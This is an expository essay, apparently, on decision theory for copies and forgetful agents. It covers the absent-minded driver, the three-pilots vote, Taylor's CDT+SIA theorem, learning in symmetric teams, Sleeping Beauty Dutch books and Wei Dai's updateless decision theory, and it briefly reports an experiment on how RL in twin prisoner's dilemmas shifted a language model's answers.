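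He has more trouble saying which beliefs would be reasonable. Suppose all ideally rational people should have the same credence that another ideally rational person will push. If it is below 0.925, the other person will calculate that pushing is best, so you should be certain that they will push. If it is above 0.925, you should be certain that they won't. Both conclusions contradict the credence we started with. If the credence is exactly 0.925, the other person may do either, and it is hard to see what would justify assigning exactly that probability to pushing.

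Kelley (1988), in *Reflections on deliberative coherence*, had already taken a position between the two. Kelley argues that the case Richter called Button III is not a counterexample to the principle of causal decision theory that Richter had in mind, but accepts Richter's solution to the case.

In July 2008 Richter replied in the comments on Schwarz's post. He asked why you couldn't be highly confident that you and your copy will both push. Suppose the two of you make your living this way and have pushed in all of the last 1000 shows. When you feel the urge to take the 10 euros, you can be confident that your copy feels it too. But if you know that you are going to push, you can't use causal decision theory to work out that pushing maximises expected utility. Richter concluded that anyone who decides to push, and knows it, has given up simple causal decision theory as an account of rational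 choice.

Schwarz agreed that the two can't be combined, but he kept simple CDT and gave up the assumption that an agent who reflects on its own deliberation can rationally be confident that it will push. He found this peculiar but "not actually so bad", because the surer you are that you will push, the surer you are that you would do better not to, and that ought to make you at least somewhat inclined not to push.

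Over Richter's 1000 shows, copies who always push would have earned 10,000 euros each. If the copies had stayed at a 110/119 probability of pushing and always matched, then on average both would have failed to push in about 76 shows, and each would have lost about 66,000 euros overall. There is almost no chance that such a pair would have pushed 1000 times in a row, so the record Richter describes would be overwhelming evidence that the performers don't deliberate the way Schwarz recommends.

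The appeal to strange beliefs doesn't help with this loss. It applies to an agent who is too confident that X will push, but an agent with a credence of 110/119 has the only belief that Schwarz thinks is stable under reflection, and CDT still permits it not to push. Schwarz wrote that at some point you have to start acting and become certain of what you will do, and that if you have been reflective until then, it doesn't matter under CDT which act you pick. He admitted that there was something bad about this and that he could only change the topic, either by appealing to randomisation or by limiting decision theory to rational beliefs about action. Randomisation is a good answer for copies who can randomise independently, but it would ruin exact duplicates.

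### Three pilots and one vote

Button's large penalty makes CDT's verdict look reckless. In another game with a shared goal, CDT seems to recommend excessive caution. The game comes from a November 2022 comment on Schwarz's blog by a reader who signed as D. An aircraft has three identical autopilots and does whatever the majority commands, so a single faulty autopilot can't misdirect it. Each autopilot can predict that the other two will agree with each other, in which case its own command has no effect. Its command matters only if another autopilot has failed, and then it is best to land at the nearest airport. D concluded that an autopilot following CDT could not get the plane to its destination.

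Schwarz, in *The three pilots problem for CDT*, turns this into a story about a spaceship bound for Betelgeuse. Each of three pilots votes to continue or to divert to a service station on a nearby moon, and the ship diverts only if at least two vote to. There is a small chance that cosmic rays have hit a pilot, who then votes at random. If they have, it is best to divert for medical treatment; otherwise it is best to continue. The pilots all know this and want the same thing. You are one of them, and you know the rays haven't hit you.

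| The other two pilots | You vote to continue | You vote to divert |
|---|---|---|
| Both healthy, both vote to continue | 10 | 10 |
| Both healthy, both vote to divert | 0 | 0 |
| Both healthy, votes split | 10 | 0 |
| At least one hit, both vote to continue | 0 | 0 |
| At least one hit, both vote to divert | 1 | 1 |
| At least one hit, votes split | 0 | 1 |

Your vote decides the outcome only if the other two pilots split. Healthy pilots have the same information and goals, so you would expect them to vote alike. A split would then mean that the rays had hit one of them, and you should vote to divert. Because the other pilots can reason the same way, healthy pilots who follow CDT will always take the ship to the service station, although hardly anyone needs treatment. Followers of EDT treat their own vote as evidence of how the others will vote, and they fly on to Betelgeuse. Schwarz says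 the case feels like a prisoner's dilemma, even though nobody's interests conflict.

It is also a self-coordination failure. If each pilot has a 1% chance of being hit, a healthy pilot expects about 9.8 if all healthy pilots vote to continue and only about 0.02 if they all vote to divert. Yet when all of them vote to divert, no pilot can do better by changing only its own vote. Switching to "continue" alone usually changes nothing, whereas a copy that switches to stag alone in the stag hunt loses its hare.

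Schwarz finds what he calls a loophole in the third row of the table. If two healthy pilots might vote differently, your vote could decide whether a healthy crew stays on course. Voting to continue would then gain 10, whereas voting to divert gains only 1 when the rays have caused the split. With a 1% chance of a hit for each pilot, the rays cause a split just under 1% of the time. Voting to continue is therefore better if two healthy pilots split more than about 0.1% of the time.

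This produces three equilibria. In one, all healthy pilots vote to divert. In the other two, they vote to continue with probability 0.9995 or 0.0005. At either probability, healthy pilots split just often enough to make the two votes equally good. The ship is almost certain to reach Betelgeuse if the probability is 0.9995.

Schwarz doesn't think CDT gets the pilots there if it permits all three equilibria. You wouldn't know which one the others were aiming for, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if your beliefs about them made your two possible votes exactly equal in value. So you shouldn't randomise. You should then expect the others not to randomise either, which makes a split between healthy pilots very unlikely, and you should vote to divert. This last step requires the chance of a split to be less than about one in a thousand. A pilot with slightly more doubt than that about how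 colleagues will interpret the theory should vote to continue.

His own response is to require rational agents to choose the best equilibrium when there are several. All healthy pilots then vote to continue with probability 0.9995, and none has a reason to change because each knows the others will do the same.

This response works only if the pilots' votes can differ. Schwarz's human pilots can vote differently, but D's autopilots were identical. If two healthy copies always vote alike, even when they randomise, the third row of the table has probability zero. Voting to divert is then never worse and sometimes better, so the only equilibrium left is the one in which every healthy copy diverts, and a rule that picks the best equilibrium must pick that one.

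Schwarz had also given D replies that don't depend on randomising. He said that the voting system was badly designed, and that it would be better to have each pilot decide as if the other two weren't there and to divert the craft whenever they disagreed. He also said that an autopilot whose interactions with the others are known in advance may be better seen as part of a larger agent, in which case the designer should optimise the whole. He added that this still leaves the problem of what an autonomous agent should do if it finds itself in such a badly designed system.

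## One forgetful agent: why locally best choices need not be globally best

Two copies can both end up with less than they could have had, even when they want exactly the same thing. The same can happen to a single agent who chooses twice and can't remember the first choice when making the second. Such an agent is in much the same position as a pair of copies, because it runs the same procedure on the same input both times. It has only one set of interests, so a conflict between players can't explain a bad result.

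### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second exit on the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he drives past both, he has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

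If he can't randomise, he has only two plans. Exiting whenever he sees a junction gets him 0, and never exiting gets him 1. No plan of this sort gets him home, because he would have to do different things at junctions he can't tell apart. He can do better by leaving each choice to chance. If he continues with probability $p$ at each junction, independently, he takes the second exit with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$. The value of this policy in the bar is

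$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

Tossing a coin at each junction gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The *ex ante* optimal policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives 4/3.

Suppose the driver can't randomise and sets out planning always to continue. He will pass both junctions, so when he comes to one he thinks it is equally likely to be either. Exiting now seems to be worth 2, the average of 0 and 4, while continuing is worth 1. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach a junction. But if he exits whenever he reaches a junction, he must be at the first one, where exiting gives him 0, the worst outcome.

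Suppose instead that he can randomise and plans to continue with probability 2/3. He always reaches the first junction, and he reaches the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, 3/5 of the junctions he sees are first junctions, and Piccione and Rubinstein take this as his probability of being at the first one. In general, if he continues with probability $p$, each junction is weighted by the expected number of times he reaches it per trip, which is 1 for the first and $p$ for the second. Weighting situations by how often they are expected to occur is one form of the self-indication assumption (SIA).

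What he should do with these beliefs depends on what he thinks he controls. If he assumes that whatever probability he picks now will also apply at any later junction, he should continue with probability 1/3, not 2/3, so he still wants to change his plan. CDT instead evaluates a single act at the junction where he is and holds his act at the other junction fixed:

| | At the first junction (weight 1) | At the second junction (weight $p$) | Weighted score |
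|---|---|---|---|
| **Exit** | 0 | 4 | $4p$ |
| **Continue** | $4 - 3p$ | 1 | $4 - 2p$ |

He expects $4 - 3p$ if he continues past the first junction and then follows his usual policy at the second. Continuing and exiting score equally when $p$ is 2/3, so a driver who made the best plan in the bar has no reason to change it on the road. Continuing scores higher if he thinks he is less likely than that to continue, and exiting scores higher if he thinks he is more likely to. Deliberation therefore leads him to 2/3 from any starting point, much as it led to the balance point in Button.

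Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) defend this way of reasoning in *The Absent-Minded Driver* and conclude that there is no paradox. They argue that a driver at one junction can determine only what he does there, although he knows he would reach the same conclusion at the other.

The weights can still seem odd, because they make some bets look better during the trip than before it. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper by the same three economists, describes a passenger who can buy a $30 lottery ticket at each junction. A ticket pays $100 if the car gets past both junctions, which happens on a quarter of trips. Buying one ticket before setting off loses $5 on average. Buying one at every junction gains $5 on average, because half of all trips reach the second junction, where a ticket has an even chance of winning. The passenger can't tell the junctions apart, so they will buy at both or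 at neither. SIA weights give the right answer for a choice that repeats in this way.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to Aumann and other critics, Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that the driver must hold his other act fixed. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead him to treat a change in his current act as a one-off. He will face identical circumstances at the next junction, so what he does now is surely evidence of what he will do there. This is the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory again, with a later self in place of the copy.

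### Exiting because you expect to exit

In the original problem, CDT with SIA weights leads to the best policy and no other. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, changed the payoffs so that this is no longer true. The first exit is now worth 1, the second exit is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. The driver should obviously always continue, since nothing pays more than 2 and he can be sure of getting it. The value of continuing with probability $p$ is

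$$V(p) = (1-p) + 2p^2 = 1 - p + 2p^2$$

This is 2 if he always continues and 1 if he always exits.

Suppose the driver is sure that he always exits. When he comes to a junction, he infers that it is the first, because he would never reach the second. If he continued, he would exit at the second junction and get 0, whereas exiting now gets him 1. By this reasoning, which Dai found crazy, he exits as he expected to and gets half of what he could have had.

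The same calculation as before shows how far this reaches:

| | At the first junction (weight 1) | At the second junction (weight $p$) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exit** | 1 | 0 | $1$ |
| **Continue** | $2p$ | 2 | $4p$ |

Exiting scores higher whenever $p$ is below 1/4. A driver who starts with $p$ at 0.2 gives exiting a score of 1 and continuing a score of 0.8, so he leans towards exiting. This lowers the score of continuing, because he is now less likely to continue at the second junction if he gets past the first, and less likely to be at the second junction already. When $p$ reaches 0.1, continuing scores only 0.4, and he ends up certain that he will exit. A driver who starts with $p$ above 1/4 becomes certain that he will continue.

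This is a stag hunt between two moments of one driver's life. Another of the critics, Itzhak Gilboa, modelled the original driver as two agents who are equally likely to reach the highway first and who take each other's behaviour as given. With Dai's payoffs, both agents get 2 if both would continue and 1 if both would exit. If only one would exit, there is an even chance that this agent comes first, which yields 1, and an even chance that it comes second, which yields 0:

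| | Other agent continues | Other agent exits |
|---|---|---|
| **You continue** | 2 | 0.5 |
| **You exit** | 0.5 | 1 |

The agents always receive the same payoff, so this is a shared-goal stag hunt, like the one between hunters who care only about the total catch. If the other agent continues with probability $p$, continuing is worth $0.5 + 1.5p$ and exiting is worth $1 - 0.5p$. These are equal at $p = 1/4$, the same threshold that came from the SIA weights.

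Piccione and Rubinstein found it hard to believe that anybody would think of the driver as two selves who each take the other's choice as given. They also pointed out that Gilboa's version of the original problem has an equilibrium that no single driver could reach, in which one agent exits and the other continues, for an average payoff of 2. Real copies could reach it if their doors were numbered. But a driver who follows CDT with SIA weights makes the same comparisons as Gilboa's agents, whether or not he thinks of himself as two agents.

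One might hope to help Dai's driver by letting him assume that his choice now also settles what he does later. He would then always continue, whatever he had expected of himself, because continuing at every junction from now on gets him 2 from either position. But the same assumption harms the driver in the original problem. There, the only policy that he would not want to change on the road is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19 in the bar instead of 1.33. He goes wrong because he counts the second junction twice, once as a consequence of what he does at the first and again as a place where he might already be. (The evidential theory can avoid this by using different weights.)

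Aumann and colleagues knew their approach could allow a policy that isn't the best. Piccione and Rubinstein quote their answer that an absent-minded driver can coordinate with himself only at the planning stage, before he sets out. That works if the driver made his plan at a bar and is sure on the road that it was the best one. Gilboa thought there was no planning stage, and two copies who wake up in separate rooms don't have one either. They have to work out which policy they are following at the moment of choice.

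### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) shows how the two drivers' problems are related. UDT (updateless decision theory) here means following an *ex ante* optimal policy. "Cartesian" means the model draws a sharp line between the agent and its environment.

In Taylor's setting, the environment is always in some state. Each state gives the agent an observation, and different states may give the same one. The agent chooses an act, which determines the next state, possibly together with chance. This repeats until the environment reaches a terminal state, which has a fixed value to the agent. The agent remembers nothing, so its policy can depend only on its current observation. Taylor also assumes that the expected number of steps is finite.

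The driver's problem has two states in which he must choose, a single observation, two acts and three terminal states. A shared-goal game between copies also fits this framework if the copies choose one after the other and neither knows which of them goes first. Newcomb's problem fits if the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

Let $N_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of times that an agent with policy $\pi$ passes through state $s$. Let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the value it expects if it does $a$ in state $s$ on this one occasion and follows $\pi$ on all others. The score of act $a$ after observation $o$ is then

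$$\text{score}(a \mid o) = \sum_{s \text{ showing } o} N_\pi(s)\,Q_\pi(s,a)$$

The first factor gives the SIA weights, and the second reflects CDT's assumption that the agent's other acts stay fixed. The tables for the two drivers used this formula. Dividing the weights by their sum would turn them into probabilities without changing which act scores highest.

Taylor calls a policy locally optimal if, after each observation, it gives positive probability only to acts with the highest score. This extends ratifiability from acts to policies. The theorem is that every *ex ante* optimal policy is locally optimal. The converse is false, because always exiting in Dai's problem is locally optimal but worth only half as much as always continuing.

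Dai's problem also shows why the theorem is true. The value of the driver's policy is $1 - p + 2p^2$, so its slope is

$$\frac{dV}{dp} = 4p - 1$$

This slope equals the score for continuing minus the score for exiting. Continuing therefore scores higher at the junction when raising $p$ slightly would improve the policy, and exiting scores higher when lowering it would. No small change can improve a best policy, so if the best $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there must be zero and the two scores must be equal. If the best $p$ is 1, as it is here, the slope there can't be negative, so continuing must score at least as high as exiting. The same holds in the original driver's problem, where the slope of $4p - 3p^2$ is $4 - 6p$, which is also the difference between his two scores.

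The slope of Dai's formula at $p = 0$ is −1, so always exiting passes the same test. To see what the test leaves out, suppose the driver raises his probability of continuing from $p$ to $p + \varepsilon$. The value of his policy changes by

$$V(p+\varepsilon) - V(p) = (4p-1)\,\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon^2$$

The term in $\varepsilon$ adds up the effects of changing his behaviour at one junction while leaving it alone at the other. The term in $\varepsilon^2$ is the extra gain from changing both on the same trip. For a driver who always exits, the total is $-\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon^2$. If he raises his probability of continuing to 0.1, he loses 0.1 from the first term and gains 0.02 from the second. He breaks even at a probability of 1/2, and at 1 he loses 1 and gains 2. CDT compares acts using only the first term, so it leaves out everything he could gain from coordinating with himself.

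The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose that after some observation a policy sometimes leads to act $b$, although $a$ has a higher score. Move a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from $b$ to $a$. When this changes exactly one act in a run, the average effect is a gain proportional to the difference between the two scores. The chance that it changes two or more acts in the same run is of the order of $\varepsilon^2$, so for small enough $\varepsilon$ these runs can't cancel the gain. The new policy is therefore better, and the old one can't have been optimal.

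This argument covers only small changes in policy, so it applies to any policy that is better than its close neighbours, even if a distant policy is much better. Even a policy that is worse than its neighbours can be locally optimal by Taylor's definition. In Dai's problem, $p = 1/4$ meets the definition because the two acts score the same there, although it is the worst policy, worth only 0.875.

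Readers of Taylor's post traced the result to Piccione and Rubinstein, who showed that an optimal policy is consistent when each of the driver's selves controls only its own act. Another reader noted that Aumann and colleagues, and more recently Theodore Korzukhin, gave examples of other policies that are also consistent in this sense.

### How far the theorem reaches

In some problems, CDT with SIA weights recommends the *ex ante* optimal policy. Cooper and colleagues work through Newcomb's problem for an agent who might be a simulation that the predictor is running. If the agent is the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If the agent is real, taking only that box loses $1,000. If the two are equally likely, taking only the opaque box gains $499,500 on average, so CDT recommends it. This assumes that the simulation cares about the money the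 real agent will get.

They extend this to a predictor who is right only 75% of the time by supposing that the predictor tosses a coin and runs a simulation only on tails. Under SIA, the agent then has a 1/3 probability of being the simulation, and taking one box is still better by about $333,000. This advantage doesn't depend on what the agent expects itself to do, so there is only one locally optimal policy and the agent can't get stuck at a worse one. In the stag hunt, being unsure which copy you are doesn't prevent getting stuck, because the best act in either room depends on what happens in the other.

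The theorem also requires the decision points to share a goal. When two selfish copies in a prisoner's dilemma both cooperate slightly more often, each gains from the other's change and loses from its own. Only the loss counts in its causal comparison, so the best shared policy fails Taylor's test. Hunting stag passes the test for selfish copies in a stag hunt, but only because of the particular payoffs.

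The agent must also be able to randomise independently each time it chooses. Cooper and colleagues show that their own results depend on this assumption. For example, the driver who couldn't randomise did best by planning to continue at every exit, but on the road he gave exiting a value of 2 and continuing a value of 1. The proof doesn't apply to him because he can't make a small change to his policy. Piccione and Rubinstein thought this was the strongest form of the paradox, and they saw no reason why an account of rational choice should assume that everyone can randomise.

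Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, found a further exception to the theorem, which assumes that observations sort the decision points into separate groups. This means that if the driver at one junction thinks he might be at another, then at the second he also thinks he might be at the first. Board dropped this assumption and constructed a case where following the best plan is not the best choice when the time comes to act.

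### Learning by small improvements

A learner that improves its policy a little at a time can get stuck in the same way as an agent that reasons about one act at a time. Suppose a driver with Dai's payoffs makes the trip many times and after each batch of trips adjusts $p$ slightly in whichever direction raises his average payoff. Two such drivers who start at 0.2 and 0.3 both average 0.88 per trip at first. The slope is −0.2 for the first driver, who lowers $p$ to 0 and ends up averaging 1. It is +0.2 for the second, who raises $p$ to 1 and ends up averaging 2. Neither makes a change that lowers his average, and neither can tell from his early results whether he started on the better or the worse side. If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a quarter of learners end up always exiting. To average more than 1, a learner who always exits would have to switch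 to continuing more than half the time.

In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study this for teams whose members all receive the same payoff. Members in equivalent positions follow the same policy, as robots do if they run the same software. The paper proves that if no small change to the shared policy would improve it, no member can do better by changing only its own behaviour, even by a large amount. The proof is close to Taylor's. If one member could gain by switching to some act, the whole team could gain by doing that act slightly more often, because the chance that this changes two members' acts at once is negligible.

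The result means such a team is stable, since no member has a reason to deviate alone, but it also limits how the team can improve. Emmons and colleagues consider a team that has trained a shared policy until it stops getting better. Their theorem implies that retraining one member while the others stay as they are cannot improve it further, so any improvement has to change at least two members together. If the shared-goal hunters both hunt hare, both have to switch to stag to do better.

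The members could also stop sharing a policy, with each changing its own slightly. Emmons and colleagues show that, outside certain degenerate games, this can help only if the shared policy involves randomising. In their example, two identical self-driving taxis each choose between passengers going home and passengers going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. The best shared policy is for each taxi to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi then starts to favour the passengers going home, the other does better to favour those going to work, and they can move step by step to earning 2. Two copies who both hunt hare aren't randomising, so small changes don't lead them to hunt stag, whether they make the same changes or different ones.

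To see how often learning finds the best shared policy, Emmons and colleagues generated games with two to five players and two to five acts each, 100 games for every combination. In some games they drew all the payoffs at random. In others, the highest payoffs always went to outcomes in which everyone did the same thing. They searched each game ten times with a standard optimisation method and ten times with the replicator dynamics, starting each search from a random policy. The replicator dynamics model how populations evolve, and they work much like the rule that led an undecided stag hunter from an even start to hare.

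In small random games, a single search was up to 93% likely to find the best policy. The chance was lower in larger random games and in coordination games, in some cases only 24%. The two methods differed by no more than a few percentage points. Taking the best result from ten searches succeeded at least 87% of the time. Nobody knew the true optimum of these games, so "the best policy" means the best that any of the 20 searches found, and the real success rates could be lower. Restarting from several places is an effective remedy for someone training a team, but it doesn't help a team that has already been trained and has to act.

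Learners with selfish goals can do even worse, because their average payoff may fall as they learn. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment in which Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 was trained on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself. At each of 70 steps, the model answered every version 16 times, and training reinforced the answers that would have scored above average against the other 15. Defecting always scores at least as well as cooperating by this measure, so the model learned to defect and its average score fell. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, had already given theoretical reasons to expect this behaviour. The model's stated opinions also changed, which was less predictable. When asked for the correct decision theory, it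 became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT. On a set of 130 questions about such cases, 24 answers moved from the evidential view to the causal one, three of them about stag hunts, and two moved the other way. The experiment used one model and very simple games, chosen to make the effect easy to detect, and does not estimate how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

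## How evidential and updateless choice coordinate copies

Evidential reasoning lets a driver who expects to exit at every junction change both acts together. But with SIA weights, this reasoning led the original driver to a worse plan because he counted the second junction twice. An evidential driver therefore needs different weights.

### Sharing out the weight of each trip

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) removes the double counting. It gives each possible history of the trip its ordinary probability, then divides that probability equally among the junctions the driver reaches in it. With Dai's payoffs, and a driver who continues with probability $p$ at each junction, the weights are:

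| History | Probability | Junctions reached | Weight at each | Value | Weight × value, summed over junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits at the first | $1-p$ | 1 | $1-p$ | 1 | $1-p$ |
| Exits at the second | $p(1-p)$ | 2 | $p(1-p)/2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Drives past both | $p^2$ | 2 | $p^2/2$ | 2 | $2p^2$ |

The last column adds up to $1 - p + 2p^2$, the policy's value before he set out. The two match whatever the payoffs, because dividing a history's weight by its number of junctions and then summing over those junctions gives back the original weight. An evidential driver with Dai's payoffs therefore always continues, as he would with SIA weights. For the original driver the total is $4p(1-p) + p^2$, so he now sticks to his plan of continuing with probability 2/3.

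SSA gives him slightly odd beliefs about where he is. If the original driver continues with probability 2/3, he assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first junction, although over many trips only 3/5 of the junctions he sees are first junctions. Dai asked why the splitting was needed, since it cancels out. Caspar Oesterheld, who had proposed this version of EDT in reply to Taylor's theorem, answered that he saw no mathematical point in it and that it only gives EDT the beliefs about one's own location that people expect it to have.

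Oesterheld's version also covers agents who might make several different observations. After observation $o$, the agent splits each history's weight only among the decision points that show $o$. It then considers doing $a$ at all of those points while keeping the rest of its policy $\pi$. The score of $a$ is

$$\text{score}(a \mid o) = \frac{1}{P(o)} \sum_{h \text{ containing } o} P(h \mid \pi \text{ with } a \text{ after } o)\,u(h)$$

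where $P(o)$ is the probability that $o$ occurs at least once, and $u(h)$ is the value of history $h$. $P(o)$ doesn't depend on $a$, because an agent's response to $o$ makes no difference until $o$ has occurred. For the same reason, $a$ has no effect on histories in which $o$ never occurs. So the response that scores highest is also the best one *ex ante*, given the rest of the policy. Every *ex ante* optimal policy passes this test, just as it passes Taylor's.

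Two exact copies in identical rooms have only one observation to respond to, so their policy is a single choice, with no other part to hold fixed. Both copies hunt stag, whether they care about the total catch or only about their own share.

### Sleeping Beauty's bets

Philosophers had already matched EDT and CDT with different weights in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she doesn't remember Monday. Halfers say that on waking she should assign heads a probability of 1/2, consistent with SSA, while thirders say 1/3, consistent with SIA.

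One way to test an answer is to look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, recounts one that Christopher Hitchcock constructed against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. If she buys every bet, she loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

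A halfer who follows CDT thinks the waking bet is fair, so a tiny discount gets her to buy it. A halfer who follows EDT reasons that if she buys it now, she buys it twice on tails. She thinks she is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 20, so she refuses. A thirder who follows CDT also refuses, because she thinks the bet is twice as likely to lose 10 as to gain 10. EDT doubles the stakes on tails and thirding doubles the odds of tails, so both double the weight of the possible loss. As Conitzer reports, Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are safe from Dutch books in this problem and in variants of it.

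*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats these two combinations as alternatives to *ex ante* optimality in games where a single player forgets. It pairs EDT with a general form of double halving, under which Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2 even after she learns that it is Monday. Oesterheld's rule also has this result, since each history contains only one Monday awakening. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses the pairing to defend the halfer position. It argues that CDT is the wrong theory for the problem, so Hitchcock's bets don't discredit a credence of 1/2.

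### Copies who see different things

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer drops this assumption, and Beauty then loses money if she follows EDT, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

In his variant, Beauty always wakes on both days and learns only the colour of her room each time. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, a bookie offers a bet that costs 20 and returns 42 if the second coin lands on grey. Whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, he offers another that costs 24 and returns 33 if the second coin landed on opposite.

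| | Grey | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet before the experiment** | +22 | −20 |
| **Bets on waking** | −24 | +9 twice |
| **Total** | −2 | −2 |

Beauty should accept the first bet, which gains 1 on average. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three of the four equally likely sequences include a white room, and in two of them the second coin landed on opposite. She therefore gives "opposite" a probability of 2/3. White and black play exactly the same part in the story, so if she accepts in a white room, she can infer that she accepts in a black one too. EDT values the waking bet at

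$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 18 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 24 = 4$$

and she accepts. She also accepts in a black room, and so she is certain to lose 2. A follower of CDT counts only the bet in front of her, which is worth $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 9 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 24 = -2$, and turns it down.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a selection effect. Beauty's choice in the white room is evidence of her choice in black rooms, which occur in three sequences. The bet pays in two of them. In the third, she wakes in a black room and then in a grey one, and the bet costs her 24. She can rule out that sequence because she sees white walls, so she counts what she gains by being the sort of person who accepts in black rooms but not what she loses. Before the experiment, she could have worked out that accepting every waking bet loses 3 on average.

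Oesterheld's formula avoids this Dutch book by holding fixed what the agent does after other observations. Beauty then values the bet at −2 and refuses it, but this also prevents her from coordinating with herself across the two colours. Suppose two hunters who care about the total catch are behind doors numbered 1 and 2, and their policy is to hunt hare in both rooms. When the hunter in room 1 considers stag, she assumes that the hunter in room 2 will still hunt hare. She therefore compares a total of 3 for stag with 6 for hare and hunts hare, as a follower of CDT would.

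She could instead treat her choice as evidence of what happens in the other room, compare 8 with 6, and hunt stag. This kind of inference cost Conitzer's Beauty money, but it does no harm in the hunt because both rooms are always occupied, so seeing the number 1 rules nothing out. Oesterheld knew of no good way for EDT to coordinate across observations in general. An agent may favour one policy after one observation and a different policy after another, and he thought only the *ex ante* standpoint would give it consistent preferences between them.

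Dai proposed two changes to Oesterheld's formula. The agent would keep the histories that its observation rules out, and it would form realistic beliefs about what its copies do after other observations. He thought the result would be close to the theory he started with.

### Updateless choice, first version

Dai described updateless decision theory in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent is an algorithm that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. It models the world as a program that runs this algorithm, or as several such programs if it is unsure what the world is like. To choose an output, it compares how those programs would run under each possible output. If the algorithm runs in two rooms on the same input, the same output appears in both. The same holds for any other program that is logically certain to give the same answers.

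McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. The value of returning output $Y$ on input $X$ is

$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_E M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

Each $E$ is a complete account of how the world programs might run, and $U(E)$ is its value. $M(X,Y,E)$ is the probability that they would run that way if the algorithm returned $Y$ on $X$. Dai called the source of these probabilities a "mathematical intuition" and did not specify how it works. The algorithm returns the output with the highest expected value. This version is now known as UDT1.0.

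When the hunters are in identical rooms, the world program runs the algorithm twice on the same input, so both hunt stag, for a total of 8, or both hunt hare, for a total of 6. The agent needs no prior guess about its copy, so a history of hunting hares can't mislead it. For Dai's driver, the world program runs the algorithm at each junction he reaches, so "continue" is worth 2 and "exit" is worth 1.

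The rule never uses the input to revise the probabilities of the world programs. A problem devised by a forum user called Psy-Kosh shows why that might be a good idea. Ten people who all want a charity to get as much money as possible sit in separate rooms. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them, picked at random, is a decider. If it lands tails, nine of them are. Each person learns only whether they are a decider. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the charity gets nothing if the deciders disagree.

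| | All deciders say yea | All deciders say nay |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads (one decider)** | $100 | $700 |
| **Tails (nine deciders)** | $1,000 | $700 |

If the ten could agree on a plan beforehand, they would agree on nay, which is worth $700, while yea averages $550. Now suppose you learn that you are a decider. This was nine times as likely on tails, so you become 90% confident of tails. If the other deciders will answer as you do, yea is now worth

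$$0.9 \times 1000 + 0.1 \times 100 = 910$$

and you say yea. So does any other decider who reasons this way, and the charity loses $150 on average compared with the plan.

The figure of 90% is correct. In twenty runs, ten with heads and ten with tails, there are 100 deciders, and 90 of them are in the tails runs. Averaging the donation over those 100 people gives $910, but this counts every $1,000 donation nine times and every $100 donation once. The average donation over the twenty runs is $550.

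UDT1.0 doesn't count donations this way. Suppose the ten people are copies, and every decider receives the same input. The world program uses the algorithm's answer once half the time and nine times the other half. Yea is worth $550 and nay is worth $700, so the algorithm answers nay. It uses the input to identify the question, which is what to say when you are a decider, but doesn't treat the input as evidence for tails.

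EDT with SSA also answers nay if it treats the copies as one agent and splits each history's weight among the deciders alone, which keeps the probability of tails at 1/2. But if the ten are different people who know their own names, a decider reaches 90% confidence in tails by ordinary inference, and SSA has no weight to split. Causal reasoning can go wrong in either case. A decider who is 90% confident of tails and expects the others to say yea gets $910 on average by saying yea and $70 by saying nay. One who expects the others to say nay gets $700 by saying nay and $10 on average by saying yea. Both answers are therefore stable, as in the stag hunt.

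*Towards a New Decision Theory* uses an example to argue that an algorithm can choose without updating and still make use of evidence. Balls are drawn without replacement from an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm receives the record of earlier draws, outputs a probability that the next ball is red, and is scored on accuracy. For each possible record, the best output is the share of red balls among those left, which is the same answer updating would give. The algorithm never receives that record in orders of drawing that don't fit it, so those orders don't affect which output is best.

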